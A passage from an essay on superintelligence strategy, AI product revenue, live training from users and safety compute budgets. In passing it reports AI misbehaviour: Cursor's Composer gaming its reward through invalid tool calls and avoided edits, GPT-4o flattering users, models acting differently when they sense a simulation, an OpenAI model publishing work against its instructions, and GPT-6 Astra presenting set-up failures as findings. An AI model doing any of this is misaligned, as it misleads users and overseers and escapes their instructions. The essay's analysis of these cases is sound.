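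Newport wants the laboratories to concentrate on useful products and follow sensible safety procedures. He adds that slowing OpenAI and Anthropic would not stop AI in general, because systems that predict protein shapes or drive cars have little to do with large language models. Donovan (2025), a former White House science official, argues in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?* that chasing superintelligence diverts money and talent from specialised tools like these. He also fears that governments will neglect problems such as climate change because they expect a superintelligence to solve them. Even a superintelligence would need accurate climate measurements, so cutting the programmes that collect them would leave it with less data. This point still holds, although his description of language models as bad at maths is out of date.

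Kapoor and his colleagues take a different view from Newport. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will determine how fast AI transforms society. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity. Factories gained much of the benefit of electricity only after their owners redesigned buildings and work around it, which took decades.

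Drug development is a more recent example. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years. A more intelligent model would lengthen the queue of drugs waiting for trials, so patients might gain more from faster and more efficient testing. This weakens the case for treating superintelligence as the route to every benefit, but it does not justify stopping AI research. Kapoor and his colleagues criticise people who rely mainly on slowing it down, and would put more effort into making society resilient, alongside alignment and other defences.

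Their argument that AI will spread slowly applies better to its benefits than to its harms. A hospital has to change its procedures before it can use AI well, but an agent can break into the hospital's computers without waiting for those changes. AI laboratories can also adopt their own models almost immediately, so slow adoption elsewhere does little to delay AI's effect on AI research.

### A prohibition with two conditions

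In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signers call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, not to be lifted before there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The statement defines superintelligence much as Bostrom does. In the preamble, the signers welcome innovative AI tools, so companies could keep developing and selling them.

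The signers included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. They also included Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; and Prince Harry and Meghan. The total later passed 100,000. The list is good evidence that the idea appeals to people who agree on little else, though signing a one-sentence statement does not commit anyone to a particular law.

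The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* repeats the two conditions, but requires consensus that superintelligence "can be done safely", where the earlier statement has "will be done". The earlier wording is stricter, because scientists might agree that a patient developer could build a superintelligence safely but expect the companies racing to build one to cut corners.

Neither condition comes with a way to measure it. Governments would have to decide which scientists count, how many must agree and which countries' publics have to consent. Consensus could also take a very long time, since developers still lack a theory of model behaviour, as Pachocki found. Supporters can reply that this is a good reason not to build superintelligence yet, though Bostrom would weigh the harm that waiting would do to people alive today.

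The declaration also rules out AI systems designed to replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown. These rules may be easier to apply than a ban on superintelligence, because inspectors could look for these features even in a system that is still worse than people at many tasks.

### Where useful AI would have to stop

Supporters of co-development have a strong reply to anyone who wants useful products without superintelligence. If general ability grows out of those products, there may be no obvious point at which a company should stop. Suppose a company sets out to build only a coding assistant. Customers ask it to handle bigger projects, then to plan them, then to deal with the related emails and spreadsheets. Each improvement is useful and none looks like a decision to build superintelligence, but together they produce a much more general system. Reflection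 planned to go from coding to all work on a computer in roughly this way.

The reply is strongest against a limit on capability. It applies to Suleyman's specialised systems once they share a general model, and to the prohibition if a government waits to act until a system qualifies as superintelligent. It is weaker against Drexler, who expects services to become extremely capable and worries more about how developers combine them and what access the services have.

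A gradual process can still have a legal limit. Driving does not become dangerous at one exact speed, but countries set speed limits anyway. Microsoft's old contract with OpenAI similarly capped the computation used for training, and the two companies could apply that cap without agreeing on a definition of superintelligence.

That contract also shows how such limits can fail. Microsoft found the cap too restrictive, and the companies changed the terms. Better methods can make a fixed cap less effective too. If MAI-Base-2 needed a quarter of the computation of OpenAI's model and outperformed it, a cap set at the amount OpenAI used would have let Microsoft train a considerably stronger model. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap or add direct tests of what models can do.

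The reply also isn't a reason to pursue superintelligence. If ordinary products could lead to it by accident, the companies that sell them need closer supervision, whatever they say their goal is. The goal still affects how a company uses its researchers and computers. OpenAI chose to put automating AI research ahead of mathematics. A company that wanted only useful products could do the opposite without first deciding exactly where superintelligence begins.

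## Whether customers' use advances the science

Supporters of co-development think that customers pay for the research and also show developers what to fix in a model, and that fixing it brings superintelligence closer. There is good evidence that use can improve a product. It is much harder to show that the improvement advances the science, or that a laboratory could not have achieved it another way.

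### How use gets into a model

The most obvious way customers' use could advance the science is through ratings. Users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, or write back to complain, and the developer uses these reactions as rewards in reinforcement learning. But a rating records only what the user thought at that moment, and laboratories can also hire people to compare answers.

Developers can often learn more from what customers do with a model's output than from what they say about it. When a programmer accepts a suggested line of code and leaves it in the program, the developer can tell, without asking, that the programmer judged it good enough to keep. Hired raters are a poor substitute here because their own programs don't depend on the code.

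Real requests can also become evaluations. CursorBench, a test from the AI code editor company Cursor, imitates the terse requests and harder problems of real programming, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. An evaluation affects a model indirectly, by influencing which version the company releases and what it trains on next. Sutskever told Patel that researchers who want good scores at launch tend to design training tasks that resemble the tests. He thinks this helps explain why models do better on tests than at work. A test based on customers' requests is a better target than an olympiad, but researchers can also train for it too narrowly.

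### Cursor's live training

The first model Cursor trained on live use was Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, which gives Cursor a lot of data on which suggestions people accept and reject. Cursor wanted Tab to make a suggestion only when the programmer was likely enough to accept it.

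To see how rewards can teach this, suppose that an accepted suggestion earns 3 points, a rejected one loses 1 point and staying silent earns nothing. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion earns on average

3*p* − (1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 1,

which is positive only when *p* is above 25%. A model trained on these points learns to keep quiet when its chances are worse than that.

ZenML's *LLMOps database* reports that the retrained Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and that the acceptance rate rose by 28%. Programmers therefore accepted almost exactly as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Tab had mainly learned when not to interrupt. Programmers probably welcomed this change, and Cursor could hardly have made it without them, but it is not evidence that Tab got better at programming.

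Composer, Cursor's more ambitious model, carries out whole programming jobs. Cursor trains it mostly in simulated workplaces. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they can simulate a computer quite faithfully but have much more trouble simulating the person directing the work. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor gives another reason to use real sessions: a model can sometimes tell it is in a simulation, and may then behave differently than it does with customers.

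The live training works like this:

1. Software in the editor records how people respond to the current version of Composer.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from these sessions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. The training system calculates how to adjust all of the model's weights, and applies the changes.
4. Cursor runs the new version through CursorBench and other evaluations, in case it has become worse in some unexpected way.
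5. If the scores hold up, Cursor gives the new version to users and starts again.

This takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. At that speed, nearly all the feedback is about the version being trained, which matters because feedback on an older version might penalize behavior that the newer one no longer shows.

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 by giving different versions to different users. The rate at which Composer's edits stayed in people's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13% and response time fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and the first two measures are close to what the training rewards, so they were the most likely to improve. Cursor did not publish the size of the test or say how much Composer would have gained from the same amount of extra training in simulation, which would help show whether customers are necessary.

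The users were also refining a model that had begun elsewhere, since Cursor built Composer on an open-source base to get something useful to customers quickly. A later version, Composer 2.5, beat Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at their lower reasoning settings. It cost $0.44 per task, against $4.14 for Opus 4.7 at its highest setting. Users' feedback may have contributed to this, but so did simulated training, and outsiders cannot separate the two effects. Some of the benefit of having a product may not come from feedback. According to AI Engineer, which runs conferences for AI developers, Cursor built its system for training Composer alongside a product that runs programming jobs on remote machines, so that the two could share tools.

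Composer also learned to cheat. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a garbled command to open a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests when it was likely to fail at a task, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures. Composer also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

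Jackson and colleagues think that live training makes such tricks a bigger risk but also less likely to succeed, because people with work to do are less likely than a simulation to accept them. They therefore see each trick as a bug report. This is plausible for programmers, who usually find out fairly soon if their code doesn't run, but less so when people enjoy the trick.

### The GPT-4o update

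In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI concluded that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It called this an early assessment and did not publish separate tests of each change, so the ratings were probably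 one cause among several.

Before the launch, OpenAI tested the model's mathematics, coding, conversation and safety, and let a small number of users try it. The results generally looked good and the users seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while and researchers were already studying related problems. The company gave the good results more weight than the testers' unease and launched the new version.

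The update reached everyone on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early use and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI then began adding tests for flattery to its launch process. It decided that problems such as deception or unreliability could block a launch even when users reacted well, and that hands-on testing should count for more. It planned an extra trial with volunteers for some updates. It had also found that many people now asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been much less common a year earlier, and it made this use a bigger part of its safety work.

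OpenAI therefore learned something from customers' use that its evaluations had missed, though the lesson was partly about a problem that customers' approval had helped to create. Approval comes immediately, but the harm may come later. Someone can enjoy being flattered today and make a worse decision next month because of it, and feedback buttons don't record the connection. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

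Cursor's main measure is better in this respect, because a programmer has to keep working with the code. Even so, Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour. Cursor expects feedback on longer jobs to be rarer but clearer, since users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. For a scientific project, the wait could be a year or more. A model that needs billions of tokens of user reactions to improve slightly would learn very little about research from such infrequent feedback.

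### A superintelligence that learns on the job

Sutskever hopes to get around this by building a much faster learner. He told Patel that the term AGI caught on as a reaction to narrow systems such as chess programs. Pretraining, which improved models at nearly everything at once, then encouraged people to imagine an AI that leaves the laboratory already able to do every job. By that standard, he says, humans are not AGIs, because they start out ignorant of most things and learn as they go.

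Sutskever defines superintelligence by its ability to learn. He imagines a system like a bright 15-year-old, which would learn to be a programmer or a doctor by doing the work. This differs from Bostrom's definition because the system would start out worse than an experienced person at most jobs.

On this view, deployment is part of the science. Releasing the system would begin a period of trial and error, and its developers would discover what it can do only while it was in use.

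Patel took the idea further, suggesting that copies of one model could learn every job in the economy at the same time and combine what they learned, which people cannot do. The combined model might be superintelligent in effect, even if it never did any AI research. Sutskever thought such a system could bring very rapid economic growth, though he would not say how rapid, because the world is large and parts of it move slowly.

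Cursor has shown that a company can collect lessons from many users and put them into one model within hours. But Cursor's engineers still choose the rewards and run the training, and they need enormous amounts of data. Sutskever's standard for learning is a teenager who learns to drive in about ten hours without anyone scoring each manoeuvre.

He thinks people can do this because they have a reliable sense of how well they are doing before they see the result. Researchers call the machine equivalent a value function. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model that takes thousands of steps to solve a problem gets a score only at the end. A value function estimates along the way how well the attempt is going, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows it was a mistake before the game ends.

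Sutskever regards people as proof that fast, robust learning is possible, but it is still a conjecture that a machine can do it. He said he had opinions about the principle behind such learning but could not discuss them freely. Patel's idea of combining the copies' knowledge is also untested, and customers might not allow it, since a copy that had worked in a bank would contain the bank's secrets. Companies already wanted Reflection's Asimov to keep their code inside their own cloud.

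Even if Sutskever is right, his argument gives only limited support to selling products now. Customers would matter a great deal once a fast learner existed, because it would learn from their work, but they have much less to offer researchers still trying to invent one.

### Discoveries by unreleased models

Some of the best results of 2026 came from models that customers could not yet use. The clearest example concerns a question the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946: if you place *n* points on a flat surface, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart?

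On a square grid with a spacing of one, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at that distance. Each pair involves two points, so there are about 2*n* pairs. If the grid is shrunk until points that were five units apart are one unit apart, there are about 6*n* pairs, because 3² + 4² = 5² gives each point eight diagonal neighbours at the right distance as well as four straight ones. By choosing distances with more of these combinations, Erdős made the number of pairs grow slightly faster than *n*. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

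In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture. It replaced the ordinary grid with patterns from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics. For infinitely many values of *n*, its arrangements have at least *n* to the power 1 + δ pairs, where δ is a fixed number greater than zero. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Even a δ this small contradicts the conjecture, under which the extra part of the exponent would shrink towards zero as *n* grew.

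OpenAI (2026) describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning system not trained specifically for mathematics. Researchers gave it a collection of Erdős's problems to see whether it could contribute to research. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. The following July, the model was still only in limited internal use.

The same model contributed to AI research. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model's attempt at a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better schedule for reducing the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. It published the schedule against its instructions. Other contestants, who did not have access to the model, used the schedule, and six later record entries cited it.

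So a model can do original research before any customer has tried it. Customers of earlier models may still have contributed a good deal to it. OpenAI had been selling access to its models for six years by then, and it did not say whether it had used those customers' data to train this one. The model also used OpenAI's own tools, including its coding product Codex, though a company can build tools for its staff without selling them. Revenue from products helped pay for the computing. A laboratory could measure how much the data mattered by training two otherwise similar models, one with customers' data and one without. No leading laboratory appears to have published such a comparison.

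Mathematics is also a field where customers have unusually little to add, because a computer can often check a model's proofs. In the First Proof challenge in February 2026, entrants had a week to have their models answer ten research-level questions. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help.

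OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution in September took 88 hours. The Korean journalist Hong (2026) reports in *"AI 수학풀이, 인류 지적활동 위협"⋯필즈상 25인의 경고* that thousands of agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and used about 130 billion tokens. Computing on that scale plainly helped, but other mathematicians' ideas may have too. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University says that OpenAI took up the problem after hearing of his work and copied a distinctive approach he had developed over several months with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having had access to that research.

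### Answers and understanding

Days after OpenAI announced that result, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, criticised AI companies' approach to the field in a declaration published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but said that companies were harming mathematics by using those problems as a benchmark. They wrote that solving a problem is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

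In the past, mathematicians who solved a famous problem almost always needed a new idea. Other mathematicians spent years discussing and simplifying the idea until it could go into a textbook, and some ideas eventually became tools that everyone uses. Students also learned to do research by working on problems. If a company rushes to announce an answer and moves on to the next, other people have to do the work of discussing and simplifying it, and they may have less reason to.

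OpenAI had made a similar mistake when it aimed for users' thumbs-ups and got flattery. A thumbs-up usually goes with a helpful answer, and a solution to a famous problem usually came with a new insight. Both become less reliable signs of helpfulness or insight when a company aims for them directly.

Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people need understanding to know which answers to ask for. If Cohn is right, customers are a poor guide to fundamental research, since their requests reflect what they already understand. The race for answers may also lead researchers to keep promising ideas to themselves. Willison (2026) quotes Tao's warning that even a rumour about someone's work can now set off a huge AI effort to "flatten" the problem before the original project has reached its potential.

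More than 7,000 people had signed the declaration within a week, but not all mathematicians agreed with it. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies that mathematicians have changed their idea of understanding before. For example, they accept the classification of finite simple groups, although the proof runs to thousands of pages and no one person can fully absorb it. Nguyen thinks groups of mathematicians will learn to interpret AI's proofs in the same way.

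In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026), another Fields medallist, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He failed, but while looking at the differences between successive cubes he discovered a general rule about powers. He would not have learned that rule if a machine had given him the proof. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, suggests that universities give good explanations the kind of credit they have traditionally given new proofs, which would reward people for the explaining that AI companies leave undone.

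The Erdős result does fairly well even by the medallists' standard. Thomas Bloom, who contributed to the companion paper, asked whether mathematicians now understood discrete geometry better and answered with "a moderated yes". The proof had shown that number theory is much more relevant to such questions than they suspected. Bloom and his colleagues learned this from a published proof, so OpenAI could advance mathematics without selling the model that wrote it.

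Most research doesn't begin with a problem as well defined as Erdős's. Epoch AI tested models on work its staff do, such as planning research projects and designing charts, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task to the model. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% in October.

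The models did better at clearly defined tasks than at ones that required judgement. They could suggest promising directions for research but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, whereas a careful human researcher would have suspected a fault in the set-up.

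Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six met the standard for employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

One organisation's tasks are a small sample, and the gap may close quickly. Epoch had already dropped a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. But OpenAI and Anthropic have had years of feedback from customers, and their best public models still lack the judgement that open-ended research needs. Either that feedback does not contain what models need to learn such judgement, or the companies have not yet worked out how to use it.

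Epoch's test is a good example of learning from use. Its staff turned their own work into an evaluation and published what went wrong, so any laboratory can learn from the results, even one with no customers. But Epoch can only test models it has access to, so it cannot test those of a laboratory like SSI that does not share them.

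## Whether product revenue pays for research or draws it away

Even if customers teach a laboratory little about intelligence, their money can buy the computers it needs for research. But the laboratory must also use computers and staff to serve those customers, which leaves less for research than its budget suggests. Sutskever makes this point when he defends having no products. Whether products leave a laboratory with more resources for research depends on how much its customers pay and how much it costs to serve them.

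### What customers pay for

Anthropic published detailed accounts in October 2026, before a planned sale of shares to the public. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, put its revenue at $4.6 billion for the whole of 2025 and $33.2 billion for the nine months to September 2026. The third quarter alone brought in $17.0 billion, against $1.4 billion a year earlier. Anthropic lost $1.3 billion on its operations over the nine months, so customers covered about 96% of its costs, research included. (Its headline loss of $104 billion was mostly an accounting effect of its rising valuation.)

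OpenAI was much further from covering its costs in 2025. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites press reports of OpenAI's audited accounts, which put revenue at $13.07 billion and costs at $34 billion. Revenue therefore covered about 38% of costs, and OpenAI needed investors' money for most of the rest.

Having customers also makes it easier to raise money. SSI had raised about $7 billion by the summer of 2026 without selling anything. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that the company was spending close to $40 billion a year on computing by the third quarter. At that rate, Anthropic could pay for its computing for about three years without any sales, though investors are unlikely to have given it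 so much if it had no sales.

### How laboratories divide their computers

Outsiders have only rough figures for how laboratories use their computing power. The OpenAI figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and its earlier work, and rely partly on press reports. The Anthropic figures come from the company's IPO filing, as reported in Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

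| Company and period | Research and training | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion | About $1.8 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Most of $8.9 billion | Less than a third of $8.9 billion |

OpenAI spent about $8 billion on computing for research and training in 2025, up from $5 billion in 2024. Their share of its computing fell from nearly three-quarters to about half as products took up more of the total. The $8 billion is an estimate based on OpenAI's commitment to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which puts the 2025 budget at about $17 billion.

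Customers did not pay for all of that growth. If serving them cost the other $8 billion or so, about $5 billion of their $13 billion was left for salaries, sales and research. Anthropic's products did much better in the first half of 2026, when they brought in $16.3 billion and cost less than $3 billion in computing to serve. The difference was more than Anthropic's entire computing bill for those six months, although the company also had to pay staff and other costs.

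These figures probably understate how much computing OpenAI's customers use. Microsoft also serves OpenAI's models to its own customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* calls it debatable whether to count the computers Microsoft uses for this as OpenAI's.

"Research" covers very different kinds of work. Epoch AI found that the final training runs of released models took only 9.6% of OpenAI's research and training budget in 2024. The figures for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai were 22.6% and 12.3%. Most of the money went to other things, such as experiments and models that the companies never released. It could have paid for a lot of work on new ways of learning, but also for experiments to make chatbots cheaper. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much goes to the kind of research Sutskever thinks the field needs.

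In the short run, customers and researchers compete more directly for computers. Anthropic usually contracts for computers 12 to 18 months ahead, so if demand jumps, it can take computers from its researchers, turn customers away or rent more at short notice. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, which cost significantly more than computing under its long contracts. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic gave this expense as a main reason for its return to a loss, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before.

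Staff time is harder to measure because no laboratory appears to publish how much of its researchers' time goes to products. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, including about 250 that had each brought in more than $10 million. Customers that large expect new features and technical support. Reflection, with far fewer people, put its product aside for about a year to build a model.

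### Sutskever's comparison

In the November 2025 interview, Patel asked Sutskever how SSI could tell which of 50 different ideas was the next transformer without the computing power its rivals had. Sutskever replied that SSI had raised $3 billion and had more computing power for research than people assumed. He said its rivals had raised more but used much of their computing power to serve customers. He added that they had to hire engineers and salespeople and assign researchers to product features.

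Patel pointed out that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever answered that it matters how the money is used. He said the other companies' research budgets were fragmented because they had more kinds of model and more projects.

Some arithmetic shows how fragmented they would have to be. Suppose SSI spreads its $3 billion over three years and puts all of it into one line of research, which then gets $1 billion a year. A rival that spends *B* billion a year, split evenly over *n* lines, gives each one *B*/*n* billion. SSI's line is better funded only if

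*B*/*n* < 1, or *n* > *B*.

At $5 billion the rival would need more than five lines, and at $6 billion more than six. A company that works on text, images, video, speech and coding could easily have that many, so Sutskever's answer is reasonable if SSI pursues only one line. But if SSI pursued two, the rival would need more than 10 or 12, respectively.

The even split is the weakest assumption. A large laboratory can start with 20 small projects and move most of its money to whichever one works. A better base model or faster training software is also useful to nearly all of its projects. SSI has to pay salaries out of its $1 billion, while Patel's figure for OpenAI excluded much of the cost of running a company.

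The comparison also leaves out that SSI's $3 billion is a fixed sum that would be gone after three years, whereas OpenAI's customers keep paying and its budget keeps growing. If OpenAI again gives half its computing to research and training in 2026, that half will cost about $25 billion. SSI has raised more since the interview, but even $7 billion over three years is only about $2.3 billion a year. OpenAI would have to split its $25 billion evenly over 11 lines before SSI's single line was better funded.

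Sutskever could accept all this and still prefer his position. He thinks new ideas are scarce and cheap to test. If he is right, his rivals gain less from their extra billions than it seems, at least until an idea works and needs scaling up.

### Anthropic's case for a commercial business

Anthropic wants revenue for a different reason. It argues that safety researchers need to study frontier models, because some dangerous behaviour appears only in very capable systems. Training those models costs billions, and a company needs revenue from customers to keep doing it. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic writes that commercial success lets it do research on frontier models and gives it more influence over policy and industry norms.

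Amodei's comparison with bacteria and Pachocki's example of monitoring written reasoning both support the part about needing capable models.

It is less clear that safety researchers have to work for a company that sells such models. METR and the UK AI Security Institute have found serious problems in models they did not build. But they depend on developers for access, and METR could not publish much of its best evidence about Anthropic. Researchers inside a company can retrain a model to see whether a fix works, which outsiders usually can't do with a closed model. A government could fund a frontier laboratory with no customers, but that would cost tens of billions of dollars a year.

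The main objection is that commercial pressure then sets the pace of research. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan for "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. On that reading, Anthropic, which was founded to make AI safe, would have a commercial reason to speed up the development its chief executive most wants to slow down.

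Anthropic's revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of several versions of Claude Opus and to the quality of OpenAI's Astra. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts also took about $600 million off revenue growth. A company that delayed a model for safety testing could expect to lose sales within months.

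Anthropic's costs are largely fixed. It has committed about $895 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, though the payments are spread over roughly two decades. Its customers have not made comparable commitments. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that Anthropic's commitments could squeeze its margins if demand slows. Strauss and O'Reilly compare the company to an airline that has to pay for its leased aircraft whether or not the seats are full.

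Anthropic's legal structure gives it some protection from pressure to go faster. According to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the responsible development of AI. A trust with no financial stake will generally choose most of the board, and the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. New shareholders will therefore find it hard to force the company to go faster, but most of the pressure comes from customers and suppliers, who can exert it without a vote.

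A company could use its computers to serve customers instead of training the next model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes slowing AI in roughly this way. In its example, a laboratory cuts capabilities research from 66% of its computing to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers. People who fear that safety research is falling behind might therefore welcome products that take computing away from capabilities research, as long as they don't also take it from safety research.

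A single company would find this hard to keep up, because customers would leave for a rival's newer model. Companies that agreed to do it together would need a way to check on each other. Dean and Larsen suggest that each company log all its computing work and publish the totals. They think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

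Revenue pays for safety research only if safety researchers get some of the computers it buys. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find out how people could control AI far more intelligent than themselves. The company promised the work "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years".

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to the 20% of computing power that OpenAI had promised (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). It received a much smaller amount in the normal quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. One source said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. The team did publish research on using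 a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source said that the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, which summarises a later *New Yorker* investigation, puts the team's share at 1% to 2%.

Sutskever left in May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. On 17 May, Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 and reassigned its members. Fortune (2024) listed eight more departures by late August, including John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders.

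Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and said that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They emphasized testing models under development more than theories about how to control future ones. The superalignment team had not been set up to do that, though it may be a sensible way to do safety research. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions about the 20%.

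Leike blamed products, and he was in a good position to know. But OpenAI spent nearly three times as much on research and training in 2024 as on serving customers, according to Epoch AI's figures, so most of the computing the team wanted was probably going to other researchers. Some of them were preparing products, such as GPT-4o, which came out the week Leike left. Others might have been given the computing ahead of his team even in a laboratory with nothing to sell. Office politics also mattered. Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after Sutskever voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and lost his influence, though one said the team had been short of computing from the start.

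The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only computing that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of that year OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A fifth of that is about 21,000. Two years later OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million, so the team's chips would have been only about 1.2% of the total even if OpenAI had handed over every one. (The true figure could be higher if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.)

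### Safety spending since then

Laboratories publish very little about what they spend on safety. Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 separate research from serving customers, but not safety from other research. No leading laboratory appears to have released its own figure for safety spending that year.

Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026. Safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's research and development computing in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research driven by AI took about 12%.

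Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing than training a frontier model, so the share does not directly measure the effort put into it, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports. For example, someone who reads through a model's answers looking for signs of deception may need a lot of time but few chips. But Leike's team said it could not get the chips it needed, so a low share can also mean that researchers lack computing. The share also depends on what counts as safety research, since training a model to follow instructions can make it both safer and easier to sell.

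If two-thirds of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, even 6% of that would be about $360 million, or roughly $700 million a year. In the comparison with Patel's figures, SSI could have spent only $1 billion a year on everything. Anthropic's customers have therefore probably paid for more safety research than the company could have done without them.

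For every dollar of computing they have paid for in safety research, they have also paid for almost $16 in other research and development, much of it meant to make the next model more capable. The $700 million is good news for someone who mainly wants more safety research, but the ratio is what matters if the aim is for safety research to catch up with capabilities.

One week's figure from one company isn't enough to tell whether that ratio is improving. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures, which would make them easier to trust. It has also discussed reserving computing power for safety work. If it reserved a share of whatever computing power it had at the time, the amount would grow as its total grew, whereas OpenAI's promise covered only the computing power it had secured by one date.

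## Whether release makes the next system safer

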